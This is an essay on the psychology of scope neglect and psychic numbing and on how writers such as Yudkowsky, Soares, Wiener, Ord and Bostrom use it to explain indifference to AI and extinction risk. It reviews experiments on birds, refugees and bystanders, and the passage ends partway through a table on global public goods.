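# Psychic numbing and scope neglect as explanations for indifference to AI risk

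## The psychology of scope neglect and psychic numbing

A number of AI researchers think that advanced AI could kill everyone alive, yet many people who have heard this claim seem unmoved by it. Many of them presumably don't believe it, but several writers on catastrophic risk have proposed another explanation that would apply even to believers, which is that human feeling does not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. They borrowed the idea from experimental psychology, where the evidence comes from studies about oil-soaked birds, tap water and refugees.

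An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. Writers often use *scope neglect* and *psychic numbing* interchangeably, but they have different meanings. Scope neglect, or scope insensitivity, is the tendency to value a benefit or harm with little regard to its size. It describes the answers people give (dollar amounts, ratings, votes), so someone can show it while feeling a great deal. Psychic numbing is the weakening of feeling as the number of victims grows. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton coined the term in 1967 for the shutting-off of emotion that let rescue workers keep going after the bombing of Hiroshima. The psychologist Paul Slovic gave it its present use in *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), arguing that when people watch a genocide from far away, their numbness protects nobody and ends in apathy.

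*Compassion fade* is a drop in sympathy or helping as attention moves from one victim to many, so that a hundred victims get less than one would have. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* distinguishes this from a weaker effect, in which the response levels off and the hundredth victim adds almost nothing.

### Birds and refugee camps

In the best-known experiment, from 1992, William Desvousges and colleagues told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, which the birds mistook for water, and asked how much they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. Groups told that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds died this way each year gave mean answers of $80, $78 and $88 respectively. *An Analysis of Dollar Responses to Public Issues* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) reports this alongside several similar results. Residents of four western US states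 would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 of the states' wilderness areas than to protect one. British respondents offered 29% more for a road-safety programme that prevented three times as many injuries. In one laboratory study, a tenfold change in the number of lives saved made no difference.

Their explanation is *valuation by prototype*. The story about the ponds calls up an image, perhaps of one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and the feeling this image produces determines the dollar figure. The number of birds is not part of the image, so it has little influence unless something draws attention to it. Even then, people tend to add something for the number when they should logically multiply by it. Kahneman and Ritov showed people messages about species in decline, varying how appealing the species was and how far its population had fallen. A larger decline raised people's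 ratings and contributions by about the same amount whether they liked the animal or not.

A rival account, also partly Kahneman's, is the *purchase of moral satisfaction*. In 1992 Kahneman and Jack Knetsch argued that people answering such surveys are paying for a good feeling about themselves. How much they will pay for that feeling depends on the person, so they offer no more to save 200,000 birds than 2,000. Many economists were unmoved, because they considered people's motives irrelevant as long as they really would pay. The prototype account seems more general, because it also covers judgements in which nobody buys anything. People who rate an unpleasant experience afterwards, such as holding a hand in cold water, largely ignore how long it lasted, and it is hard to see how moral satisfaction could explain that.

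With human lives the standard reference is Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*. They told 162 students about Rwandan refugees in Zaire who would die of a water-borne disease without clean water. A small country could send a plane whose purification equipment would keep about 1,500 people alive each day. In some scenarios the plane went to a camp of 11,000, in others to a camp of 250,000. The students rated the benefit at 6.46 on a scale from 0 to 8 for the small camp and 4.54 for the large one, and they chose to send the plane 93% of the time against 59%. (These figures leave out the 17% who had wrongly concluded that the plane would save more people in the small camp.)

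In another of their experiments, students acting as head of a charitable foundation said how many lives a medical treatment must save to deserve $10 million. Among the 65% whose answers rose with the disease's death toll, the median was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000. But when the same students saw three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save, more than 60% ranked them by lives saved. So the effect is real, but it shrinks a good deal when people can compare options.

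Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues called their finding *psychophysical* numbing to distinguish this failure of perception from the emotional shutdown Lifton had in mind. Their finding also differs slightly from the one about the birds, because people were responding to proportions. The plane saves 1,500 people in either camp, and only the number left unsaved changes. Slovic and others found the same in a study of airport safety, where students gave more support to equipment that would save 98% of 150 lives than to equipment that would save 150 lives. Taken at face value, this ought to help the case for preventing extinction, since a measure that prevented it would save 100% of those at risk. Anyone who cites the refugee study to explain indifference to extinction needs to say why it doesn't.

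### Slovic's two curves

Slovic described two ways people might value saving lives. The first comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli. In many experiments, the strength of a sensation grows as a power of the stimulus, with an exponent below one. If the exponent for brightness is 0.5, a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. If people value lives in the same way, each additional life saved adds less perceived value than the one before. They would value saving the first person highly but see little difference between saving 87 people and saving 88.

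But that curve never falls, so Slovic saw that it explained apathy poorly. If it fully described people's reactions, they would respond strongly to the first deaths and keep responding as the toll rose. He therefore offered the other curve, which is highest at a single victim, starts to fall at two, and collapses at some larger number, when the victims become what he calls "a statistic".

The evidence for the falling curve comes from donations. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked Israelis to help pay for sick children's treatment. The target was 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) whether the appeal showed one child or a group of eight. Single children drew far more money than the group. But when people had to choose between one child and the other seven, 69% gave to the seven. Daniel Västfjäll, Ellen Peters and Slovic found that people donated less to two hungry children together than to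 either child alone.

Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic let people donate up to $5 of what they had just earned in an experiment. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, some read figures on the millions facing hunger in several African countries, and some read both. Rokia's story alone raised much more than the figures alone. Adding the figures to her story lowered the average donation to $1.43, which was not reliably higher than the $1.14 average for the figures alone.

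These experiments compare responses to one victim with responses to two, to eight, or to a page of statistics. None of them measures how concern changes as the number of victims rises from there to mass death. Slovic conjectured that it continues to decline, describing this as a pattern that valuation "might follow". He supported the conjecture with history, chiefly the world's failure to stop the killing of some 800,000 people in Rwanda, but he also granted that political obstacles and physical danger deter intervention.

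Researchers also disagree about what causes the flattening. Slovic thinks emotions evolved to protect individuals and small groups from immediate dangers and cannot scale up. Christopher Olivola, in work described by the British Academy, attributes the flattening to experience. He argues that because most deadly events kill few people, we distinguish between small death tolls more finely than between large ones. If so, the numbing should vary from country to country with the disasters people are used to hearing about.

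### A worked example, and a misplaced decimal

If the rising curve is right, and the response to *N* deaths grows as *N* to the power *a*, then the death of all 8 billion people would move us 800 to the power *a* times as much as the death of 10 million.

One study often serves as a guide to the exponent *a*. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade report that Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell asked people what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from chlorinated drinking water. When the risk rose from 0.004 to 2.43 annual deaths per 1,000, a factor of about 600, willingness to pay rose from $3.78 to $15.23, a factor of four. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* repeats the figures. They imply that *a* = ln(4.03)/ln(600), or about 0.22. At that value, the end of humanity, with 8 billion deaths, would weigh only about 4.3 times as much as a catastrophe on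 the scale of a very large war, with 10 million deaths, because 800 to the power 0.22 is about 4.3.

The 600 appears to be a mistake. Carson and Mitchell's own account of the study, *Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks* (2000), gives the smallest risk as 0.04 deaths a year per 100,000 people, and the 2.43 is also per 100,000, so the increase is about 61-fold. The account uses "per thousand" in places, which may have caused the mistake. With the same dollar figures, *a* is about 0.34, and the 800-fold increase in deaths raises the response nearly tenfold.

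Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite experiments in which people's judgments of the death tolls of wars had an exponent of 0.32. When the experimenters gave the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99 and the numbing almost disappeared. The table shows what each exponent would imply if it held up to the point of extinction. A strictly proportional response would be 800 times as strong.

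| Source of the exponent | *a* | Response to 8 billion deaths, relative to 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Birds in oil ponds | 0.02 | 1.15 times |
| Water study as usually quoted | 0.22 | 4.3 times |
| Deaths per war | 0.32 | 8.5 times |
| Water study, decimal corrected | 0.34 | 9.7 times |
| Carson and Mitchell's own fitted slopes | 0.36 to 0.63 | 11 to 67 times |
| Deaths per day of war | 0.99 | about 750 times |

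I would not rely on any single row, and the spread between rows is another reason for caution. The extrapolation also goes very far beyond the data. The water study took place in Herrin, Illinois, a town of about ten thousand people, so even the largest risk it covered amounts to less than one death a year. The respondents were also paying partly for their own safety, out of a household budget, which is different from feeling for strangers.

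### How the findings have held up

Carson and Mitchell never accepted that their study showed scope neglect. They interviewed 237 residents in person for about half an hour each, using a chart that compared the risk with familiar ones such as smoking, and randomly assigned them to a set of smaller or larger risk reductions. In the group with the smaller set, 87% would pay nothing for the smallest reduction. In the other group, 58% would pay nothing for its smallest reduction, 2.43. Their statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that the size of the risk made no difference. *Sequencing and nesting in contingent valuation surveys* (Carson and Mitchell, 1995) had also reported a test that rejected insensitivity to scope.

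This was part of a long dispute over contingent valuation, the use of surveys to price things that no market sells. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, conceded that surveys can produce scope neglect but blamed bad design. Respondents may doubt that the programme will deliver, or may take a small programme to stand for a larger one. Carson counted more than thirty tests that used separate samples, though critics had claimed there were few. He also re-examined Kahneman's much-cited finding that Toronto residents would pay "only slightly" more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area. The original graph showed a difference of about 50%, with no statistical test. Exxon sponsored a volume of research critical of the method, while the US Environmental Protection Agency helped pay for the water study. Carson lists Desvousges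 and Kahneman among those who testified for oil and chemical companies.

The two camps disagree less than their tone suggests. Carson tests whether people will pay *more* for more, and he says plainly that his tests cannot settle *how much* more. Kahneman and his colleagues grant that people respond to size when the numbers are easy to interpret or compare, but maintain that the response is still far too small. For tap water, economists expect people to pay less for each further bit of safety, so a flattening curve need not be an error. Such a curve is harder to defend if every life counts equally, as Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues assume. Overall, people do respond to scale, but the response is usually less than proportional and depends heavily on presentation. The flat response in the bird study looks like an extreme case.

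The evidence for the falling curve is weaker. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman ran a preregistered replication of the Rokia study, with methods and analysis fixed in advance, and did not find that people gave more to the identified girl than to the statistical victims. This removes one of the main supports for the claim that compassion collapses as numbers grow, though Kogut and Ritov's experiments are separate evidence and would need their own replications.

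This result does not weaken the evidence for scope neglect in the same way. The Rokia study varied whether the victim had a name and a face, while the bird study kept the story fixed and varied only the number. If people really do give the same amount to one hungry girl as to millions of hungry people, they are ignoring a several-million-fold difference in scale, which is a nearly pure case of scope neglect. The result is a problem for explanations of *indifference*. A curve of concern that flattens as deaths increase can explain why 8 billion deaths feel little worse than 10 million, but explaining why they might feel like nothing requires a curve that falls.

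### Slovic's circle and AI

*Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) applies psychic numbing beyond charity appeals, to genocide and nuclear war, but does not discuss AI. Slovic took up nuclear war after Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, asked whether numbing was relevant to it. Slovic cites Ellsberg's account of American war plans whose expected death toll rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961, simply because the new bombs were bigger.

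The closest thing to an application to AI is a 2019 post on Arithmetic of Compassion, a website to which Slovic contributes. In *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?*, Andrew Quist summarises a book by the journalist Bryan Walsh, who counts AI among eight threats to humanity and uses Slovic's work to argue that numbing makes existential risks "of any sort" harder to face. Walsh's examples there are nuclear war and climate change, and Quist adds nothing specific to AI. Slovic's list of selected publications from 2021 to June 2025 includes titles on vaccines, organ donation, immigration and Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats, but none on AI.

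## Yudkowsky on why extinction fails to move people

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had applied this psychology to human extinction by August 2006, in a draft that became a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Most of the chapter covers general errors in human judgment, such as overconfidence and hindsight bias, but it also gives three explanations for indifference: people cannot scale their feelings to the number of dead, they treat the end of the world as a kind of story, and they stay calm because they see that everyone else is calm.

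### One more zero on paper

In his passage on scope neglect, after describing studies of birds and drinking water, Yudkowsky quotes Albert Szent-Györgyi, the physiologist who discovered vitamin C. Szent-Györgyi said he would risk his life for one suffering man, yet could talk impersonally about the destruction of cities, because he was "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a 100 million". Yudkowsky's explanation is that the brain cannot release enough neurotransmitters to feel a thousand times the grief of one funeral. He adds that when a forecast rises from 10 million deaths to 100 million, we see "one more zero on paper" and our determination to prevent the deaths does not grow tenfold.

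Yudkowsky cites nothing for the claim about neurotransmitters, but he reads the surveys as evidence of a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase in deaths adds the same amount of concern. Going from one death to 10 million takes seven such steps, and going from there to everyone alive takes just under three more. Like Slovic's rising curve, this curve never falls, so it cannot explain indifference on its own.

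Near the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky accepts that his feelings will never match the stakes: "I cannot feel our future. All I can do is try to defend it." Nate Soares, who later led Yudkowsky's institute, turned this attitude into advice in *On caring*, a 2014 post on his blog Minding Our Way. Soares imagines an internal "care-o-meter" that was built for a social world of about 150 people and cannot register billions. He thinks people who devote their lives to big problems have the same meter as everyone else, but have stopped trusting it and switched to "manual control".

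His example is a student named Daniel, who decides after an oil spill that saving one bird is worth three minutes of his time, or $3. Thousands of birds need saving, so Daniel multiplies and finds that saving them all is worth at least $50,000 to him, or roughly 17,000 birds at $3 each. He then applies the same reasoning to war, poverty and the future of humanity. By the end he won't spend even $3 on a bird, because so many other problems need the money more.

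The multiplication assumes that the feeling about one bird is the accurate one. Daniel could instead have started from the survey respondents' offer of $88 to save 200,000 birds and divided, which gives less than a twentieth of a cent per bird. Scope neglect shows that the two answers conflict, but not which one to keep. For human lives, most people would probably keep the answer for one person, so Soares's advice is better supported there. *On 'On Caring'*, a friendly reply, praises the post but rejects many of the intuitions behind it.

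### A separate magisterium

In his conclusion, Yudkowsky describes a problem beyond scope neglect. The largest catastrophes in written history killed tens of millions of people, with 25 to 50 million dead in the 1918 flu and 60 million in the Second World War. When the number is far larger, such as 500 million or everyone, he finds that people seem to stop thinking about deaths at all. Someone who would never hurt a child says that maybe humanity doesn't deserve to survive. Yudkowsky says extinction enters a "separate magisterium", a realm with its own rules, alongside myth, prophecy and films. There, people assume that predictions require no expertise and that whether the story ends happily is a matter of taste.

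Yudkowsky argues that extinction fails to move people because they judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Psychologists call this *non-extensional reasoning*. (The *extension* of a phrase is what it refers to.) The extension of "human extinction" includes the deaths of the speaker's family and friends, but the phrase doesn't bring them to mind. So people who would be outraged by a proposal to wipe out Britain, or horrified to learn that their child had cancer, discuss extinction "with perfect calm".

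Yudkowsky's chapter contains some evidence for this elsewhere, though he doesn't use it here. In a 1993 study, researchers asked business students due to travel to Bangkok what they would pay for terrorism insurance. One group offered an average of $17.19 for cover on the flight home, another $13.90 for the flights in both directions, and a third $7.44 for the whole trip. The students offered less for more cover, since the whole trip includes both flights. If catastrophes work the same way, "human extinction" could move people less than "the destruction of Paris", even though it includes the death of everyone in Paris.

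But Yudkowsky's comparisons are unfair. A proposal to destroy Britain is a threat, and a cancer diagnosis is news of something that has already happened, while a conversation about extinction usually concerns something that may never happen. People can also calmly discuss the chance of a nuclear strike on Paris, and oncologists talk calmly about cancer all day. A fair test would keep the likelihood fixed and change only the description, but Yudkowsky had no such test. He calls the idea "only an anecdotal observation of mine" and notes that nobody had yet built up an experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk.

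### Films and expected benefits

AI comes up only a few times in the chapter. In one passage, Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as if they showed something that had happened once and might happen again, even though they don't think the script is a prophecy. He calls this *generalization from fictional evidence*.

He supports this with research on *anchoring*, the effect of an irrelevant number on later estimates. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune and then guess the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 15, and 45% when it stopped at 65. Yudkowsky reasons that if a random number can influence people's judgment, a whole film should influence it more. That may be true, but he offers no evidence that a film has changed anyone's view of AI, and it isn't clear which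 way a film would change it. He suggests that films reassure people because the world ends up being saved, but *Terminator* is about machines trying to exterminate humanity, so it could just as easily make people worry more.

Yudkowsky's other passage on AI is about its benefits and the *affect heuristic*, the use of an overall good or bad feeling as a shortcut to a judgement. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues found that people who received information about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power then judged it less risky, although the information had no logical bearing on risk. The effect was much stronger under time pressure. Yudkowsky saw the same effect in his own past, when he expected the largest benefits of all from AI and it "gave me not the least anxiety". After he worked through the problems in detail, his estimate of the benefits stayed about the same, but he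 came to think that the most powerful technologies carried the most difficult risks.

This is the chapter's only account of how a particular person came to be unworried about AI, and the number of potential victims plays no part in it.

### The smoke-filled room

The *bystander effect* is the tendency of people to act less in an emergency when others are present and not reacting. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which smoke came into a room from under a door. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, while groups of three students reported it only 38% of the time. A student in the room with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the time.

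If each member of a trio had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one of them would have done so about 98% of the time. The actual rate was 38%, far lower than for a single student, even though any of three people could have responded. The gap between 38% and 10% overstates the difference between individuals, because three people could have reported the smoke in one case and only one in the other. If the members of a trio acted independently, a 38% rate for the group means about 15% for each of them. The 38% also comes from only eight groups.

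Psychologists usually give two reasons for the effect. With *diffusion of responsibility*, people recognise the emergency but hope that someone else will handle it. With *pluralistic ignorance*, they aren't sure whether there is an emergency, so they look at how others are reacting. Since everyone is trying to look calm, they all conclude that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky thinks pluralistic ignorance explains the smoke experiment and selfishness cannot, because the smoke threatened the people who ignored it.

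Neither reason depends on how many people are in danger. In a related experiment, the only victim was a student who seemed to be having an epileptic seizure. He got help 85% of the time when there was one bystander and 31% of the time when there were five. People could therefore fail to act on a threat to billions for the same reasons, without any psychic numbing.

Yudkowsky lists about ten possible reasons why more people aren't doing something about existential risk. He does not include people's weak emotional response to large numbers. The closest reason on his list is that donors may prefer projects that are more likely to succeed, "neglecting the value of the stakes". He singles out pluralistic ignorance, suggesting that people who ask why nobody else is acting may themselves be waiting to see what others do.

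He applied this to AI in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. He argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, yet people leave when they hear one because everyone then knows that leaving won't look silly. So embarrassment holds people back more than doubt does. He says there will never be such an alarm for AI, because each advance will be open to argument, and people who wait until concern is plainly respectable will wait until it is too late.

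Grace (2021) disputes the part about alarms. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm also rang, and the people sitting with actors still stayed put. Societies usually come to take a danger seriously without an alarm, Grace argues, as evidence builds up and a few people risk looking foolish early. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. Grace also notes that Darley and Latané preferred a slightly different explanation, in which people surrounded by calm companions fail to see the danger and so have no fear to hide.

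Events in 2026 look more like Grace's picture. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, reports that dozens of politicians around the world called for new AI safety rules after news broke that an Anthropic researcher had quit over safety fears. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who allowed that concern might become respectable very late, and calling for rules is easier than passing them. But a single resignation seems to have made speaking up much easier.

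### The caution against psychologizing

Yudkowsky warns readers not to enjoy diagnosing other people's biases too much. Any uncomfortable truth will look like some psychological error, he writes, so anyone who accuses an opponent of bias should first show that the opponent has the facts wrong. "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" For example, some people find a slow rise in machine intelligence more mature and sophisticated than a sudden one, but that preference isn't evidence of which will happen.

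The chapter does fairly well by this standard. Yudkowsky applies the biases to himself, calling his early forecast of a 90% chance of AI between 2005 and 2025 "complete gibberish". He discusses overconfidence only after confirmation bias, so that readers won't just use it against their opponents. And he lists reasons for inaction to answer a conditional question: if a risk is real, why aren't more people doing something about it?

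Yudkowsky leaves the question of whether any particular risk is real to the book's other chapters, including one of his own on AI. That is reasonable, but it makes this chapter easy to misuse. Someone who is calm because they think an AI catastrophe very unlikely may be mistaken about AI without having any of these biases, and the chapter gives no way to tell that person from someone who believes in the danger and feels nothing. The passage on the separate magisterium comes closest to breaking his rule, since it diagnoses people without naming or quoting any of them or asking how likely they think extinction is.

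Biases can also make people overestimate a risk. Yudkowsky describes experiments in which people judged a detailed scenario more probable than a simpler one that included it. A sceptic could cite these experiments to dismiss detailed stories about AI killing everyone. Yudkowsky would reply, correctly, that the sceptic must then say which details are improbable.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares say now

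*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares (September 2025), argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would kill everyone if anyone built it with current methods. Their fullest recent account of inaction, *Making Sense of the Death Race* in the book's online supplement, is more about the people building AI than about the public.

Yudkowsky still invokes scope neglect in his writing with Nate Soares. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%, adding that this left a 75 to 90% chance of everything going fine. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "a radical case of scope neglect". They point out that structural engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over a bridge's first fifty years. Amodei's range is 10,000 to 25,000 times that limit,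 and the risk is to everyone.

The contrast is shocking but weak evidence of scope neglect, because it compares two professions. Showing scope neglect would require the same person to respond in about the same way to a small danger and a large one. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves suggest another explanation, that AI researchers have grown used to high risks. They cite anaesthetists, who for more than two decades accepted a death rate about a hundred times today's because it looked good next to the rest of medicine. The anaesthetists made this mistake with numbers that were not too large to imagine. Or Amodei may simply think the benefits are worth the gamble. His remark fits the affect heuristic badly, since people who rely on it should see little risk where they expect great benefits, and Amodei expects both great benefits and great risk.

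The supplement gives the separate magisterium a larger role, quoting the old passage at length and applying it to executives who, Yudkowsky and Soares suspect, don't deeply believe their own warnings. Their example is someone who, when about to start a leading AI company, said that AI would probably end the world but "in the meantime, there will be great companies". They hear no grief or horror in the remark, and call this a "missing mood", a term from the economist Bryan Caplan. They present their explanation as a guess, so the idea remains about as anecdotal as it was in 2006. They also mention money, status, optimism and the belief that a rival will build the technology anyway, and conclude that not all of these explanations may be necessary.

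Yudkowsky and Soares mostly stop using numbing as an explanation when they write about politicians and the public. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which they co-wrote, says that the pace of AI caught governments and voters "flat-footed". In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares says the issue seems more fringe than it is because there has been no proper national or international conversation about it. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), he still insists that this is not a science-fiction story, which at least echoes the old complaint about films.

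Soares puts much of the blame on people who already share his fears. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) describes a dinner at which guests worried about AI would say only that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The elected official at the table replied that he was more afraid of superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would endorse it publicly. This is close to pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide their alarm from one another, and Soares's remedy is to speak bluntly.

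His evidence that bluntness works is thin. Five of the seven national security professionals whom he and Yudkowsky approached about the book praised it strongly, but most of the elected officials they asked declined to comment. If he is right, though, his claim counts against the idea that extinction is too large to feel or too much like a story to take seriously, because those listeners responded to a plain statement that everyone could die.

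## Wiener, Ord and Bostrom on numbing, inexperience and weak incentives

Jonathan Wiener is a law professor at Duke University who worked on environmental policy in the George H. W. Bush and Clinton administrations. Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom are philosophers who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Wiener and Ord treat numbing as one of several causes of neglect, and Bostrom gives it very little weight. All three put more weight on the fact that nobody has lived through an existential catastrophe, and on how little anyone gains by paying to prevent one.

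### No second try

In 1968, Garrett Hardin used the phrase *tragedy of the commons* to describe how people can ruin a resource they share, such as a pasture, because each of them gains by taking a little more while everyone shares the harm. In a 2005 review of two books on disaster, Wiener pointed out that people often avoid this. When timber or fish run short, prices rise, people notice, and many societies have set up rules in time. One of his examples is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer.

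One of the two books was *Catastrophe* by Richard Posner, an American judge, which covers events that could kill everyone, such as an asteroid strike or an engineered plague. Wiener suggested that its subject was a "tragedy of the uncommons". A shortage gets worse gradually, but such a disaster may come suddenly and only once, leaving nobody to write better rules. Bostrom (2002) had already made the same point about trial and error in *Existential Risks*: "There is no opportunity to learn from errors."

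In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) developed the phrase into a theory of why people neglect such risks. He gives three causes: the *unavailability heuristic* (people can't recall any examples), *mass numbing* (his name for psychic numbing) and *underdeterrence* (penalties fail to restrain those who create the risk). He also argues that the best reason for precaution is that we can't learn from experience with these risks, not that they are uncertain, as people often suppose. A government that is unsure about a new drug can license it for a few patients, watch what happens and adjust, but it can't use trial and error with a risk of extinction.

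Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, restates the theory in a paragraph, arguing that existential risks are too rare for regulators to learn from, too massive to arouse empathy, and too devastating for regulators to wait for one to happen before acting. The rest of the essay recommends learning from experience, by regularly reviewing old rules and using safety boards to investigate accidents, so extinction is an exception to his advice.

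Wiener doesn't mention AI in the 2005 review or in the abstract of the 2016 article, and in the 2020 essay he mentions it only as a tool for analysing risks. His argument applies best to an AI that takes control suddenly and without warning. It applies less well if AI systems cause smaller disasters first, because people could learn from those. Bostrom notes that small meteors help us estimate the danger from large ones, but he thinks most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

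### Plane crashes and extinction

The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. It may be why people overestimate the danger of plane crashes and murders, which are often in the news. Wiener's unavailability heuristic is the same habit applied to events people have no examples of to recall.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, thinks the habit of judging risks by experience serves us well with most risks, since each disaster prompts us to guard against the next. He thinks it fails completely with extinction. He writes that even when experts warn that something unprecedented is likely, people struggle to believe it until they see it, and by then it would be too late.

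An obvious objection to this comes from Slovic, whose work on numbing these writers draw on. He and other researchers found that people often overestimate rare risks they dread, while neglecting routine ones. Wiener conceded in 2005 that this complicates Posner's claim that people ignore unlikely catastrophes. Extinction is both rare and dreadful, so on these findings we would expect people to overreact to it.

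In 2016, Wiener distinguished risks that people have experienced from risks that nobody has. Nuclear accidents are rare, but people remember Chernobyl. He said the public tends to worry more than experts about risks like that. He predicted that experts would worry more about risks nobody has experienced, because they can work from theory and calculation, while the public has no memories to alarm it. Surveys about AI can test this prediction directly.

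The distinction answers the objection, but the prediction has a weakness. A danger gets onto a list like Posner's because some expert was worried about it, so experts on that danger will tend to look more worried than the public whatever the psychology. One of Posner's main examples also fits the prediction poorly. He feared that a particle accelerator might produce a strange form of matter that would convert the Earth into a small lump. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider from starting up because of dangers like this one, while physicists overwhelmingly considered it safe. Two litigants don't represent the public, but in this case laymen were more frightened than most physicists of a catastrophe nobody had experienced.

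Numbing doesn't support the prediction that experts will worry more than other people, because experts presumably can't feel a billion deaths any better. If they do worry more, it must be because they think the event is more likely or because they trust their calculations over their feelings.

People can also have vivid images of things that have never happened. Bostrom suspects a *good-story bias*, in which scenarios that make good films seem realistic because we have seen them so often. Films are more likely to show heroes defeating an army of monsters or robots than humanity dying out suddenly, with no heroes and no successors, because the sudden extinction would be dull to watch. If he is right, people will overestimate the chance of a war against robots and underestimate the chance that AI causes a quick extinction. Bostrom's idea is more precise than Yudkowsky's complaint about *Terminator*,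 because it predicts which scenarios people will misjudge and in which direction.

Bostrom offers it tentatively, though. He calls the evidence on how people estimate risks ambiguous. He cites a finding that about three quarters of motorists think they drive more safely than the typical driver, but also a study suggesting that the public's estimates of risk are roughly rational. He warns that even firm evidence about personal risks might not carry over to existential ones.

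### What is left for numbing to explain

In the 2020 essay, Wiener supports the claim about empathy with research on single victims, including the Rokia experiment. This is probably the weakest of his three causes, because that experiment's main result did not replicate and the other two causes don't depend on it.

Ord relies on scope neglect instead, and thinks that beyond some point our concern stops growing. For example, people think of any nuclear war as an utter disaster, so they don't distinguish a war between countries with a handful of weapons, which would kill millions, from a war with thousands of weapons, which would kill a thousand times as many and might destroy humanity's future.

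Ord's example of the two wars is an illustration rather than an experiment, and it may be overstated. If concern grew as slowly as it did in the tap water study, the larger war would still feel about five to ten times as bad. Like Slovic's rising curve, Ord's version of scope neglect does not explain indifference.

Earlier in the chapter, Ord offers an explanation that does cover indifference. He thinks that if a giant asteroid had a better than 10% chance of wiping out humanity later this century, there would be little debate about whether to build a system to deflect it. He concludes that people are indifferent to existential risks mostly because they don't yet believe in them, not because they doubt how much is at stake. This is an untested thought experiment, but if he is right, the availability heuristic matters much more than scope neglect, because it affects whether people believe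 in a danger.

Bostrom comes close to describing scope neglect in one sentence, where he writes that our "collective fear-response is likely ill calibrated to the magnitude of threat", but he attributes this to our never having witnessed such a disaster. He gives other reasons why so few researchers study the subject: the technologies are new, the work is speculative and crosses many disciplines, and people dislike thinking about something so depressing.

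Bostrom also says that work on existential risk offers less of a "feel-good dividend" than other good causes, because the goal is abstract and the risk isn't yet making anyone suffer. This explanation is based on emotion, but it is almost the opposite of numbing, which Slovic attributes to there being too many victims to feel for.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom puts more emphasis on the size of the loss. He says it may not be intuitively obvious how much worse an existential catastrophe is than other disasters. The world wars, the 1918 flu and the Holocaust barely show on a graph of world population, so imagining something a bit worse than those doesn't help us grasp the difference.

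He then quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. If only people alive today count, they are right, because the first war kills 99 times as many people as the second would add. Parfit thought that going from 99% to everyone was much worse because it also destroys the rest of human history. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, there would be at least 10 million billion future lives, or more than a million for each person alive now.

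Someone who gives Parfit the common answer may be showing scope neglect, having failed to take in that number. But they may instead believe that we have no duty to bring future people into existence, which would make the number irrelevant to them. We can't tell which from the answer alone.

### Who pays for safety

Wiener's third cause is underdeterrence, which can occur even if nobody is numb. The prospect of paying damages deters people from causing harm, but nobody will be left to sue a company after human extinction. Even after a smaller catastrophe, the company can't lose more than it owns. When Wiener reviewed Posner's book in 2005, the US government valued a life at about $7 million in its assessments of health regulations. At that value, 10 million deaths come to $70 trillion, far more than any company could pay.

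Governments have a similar problem, according to Ord. Protection from extinction is a *global public good*, which benefits everyone in the world whether or not they paid for it, so markets supply too little of it. Governments usually step in when a public good is local or national. But Britain has only about 1% of the world's people. If its government acted alone and cared only about its own citizens, it would pay the whole cost and count only 1/100 of the benefit. Ord puts the fraction at 1/50 for Russia, 1/20 for the United States and 1/5 for China.

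Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and provides safety worth $30 billion to the world as a whole. On Ord's fractions, this is what it is worth to each country:

| Country | Share of the benefit | Value to its own citizens | Worth paying for alone? |
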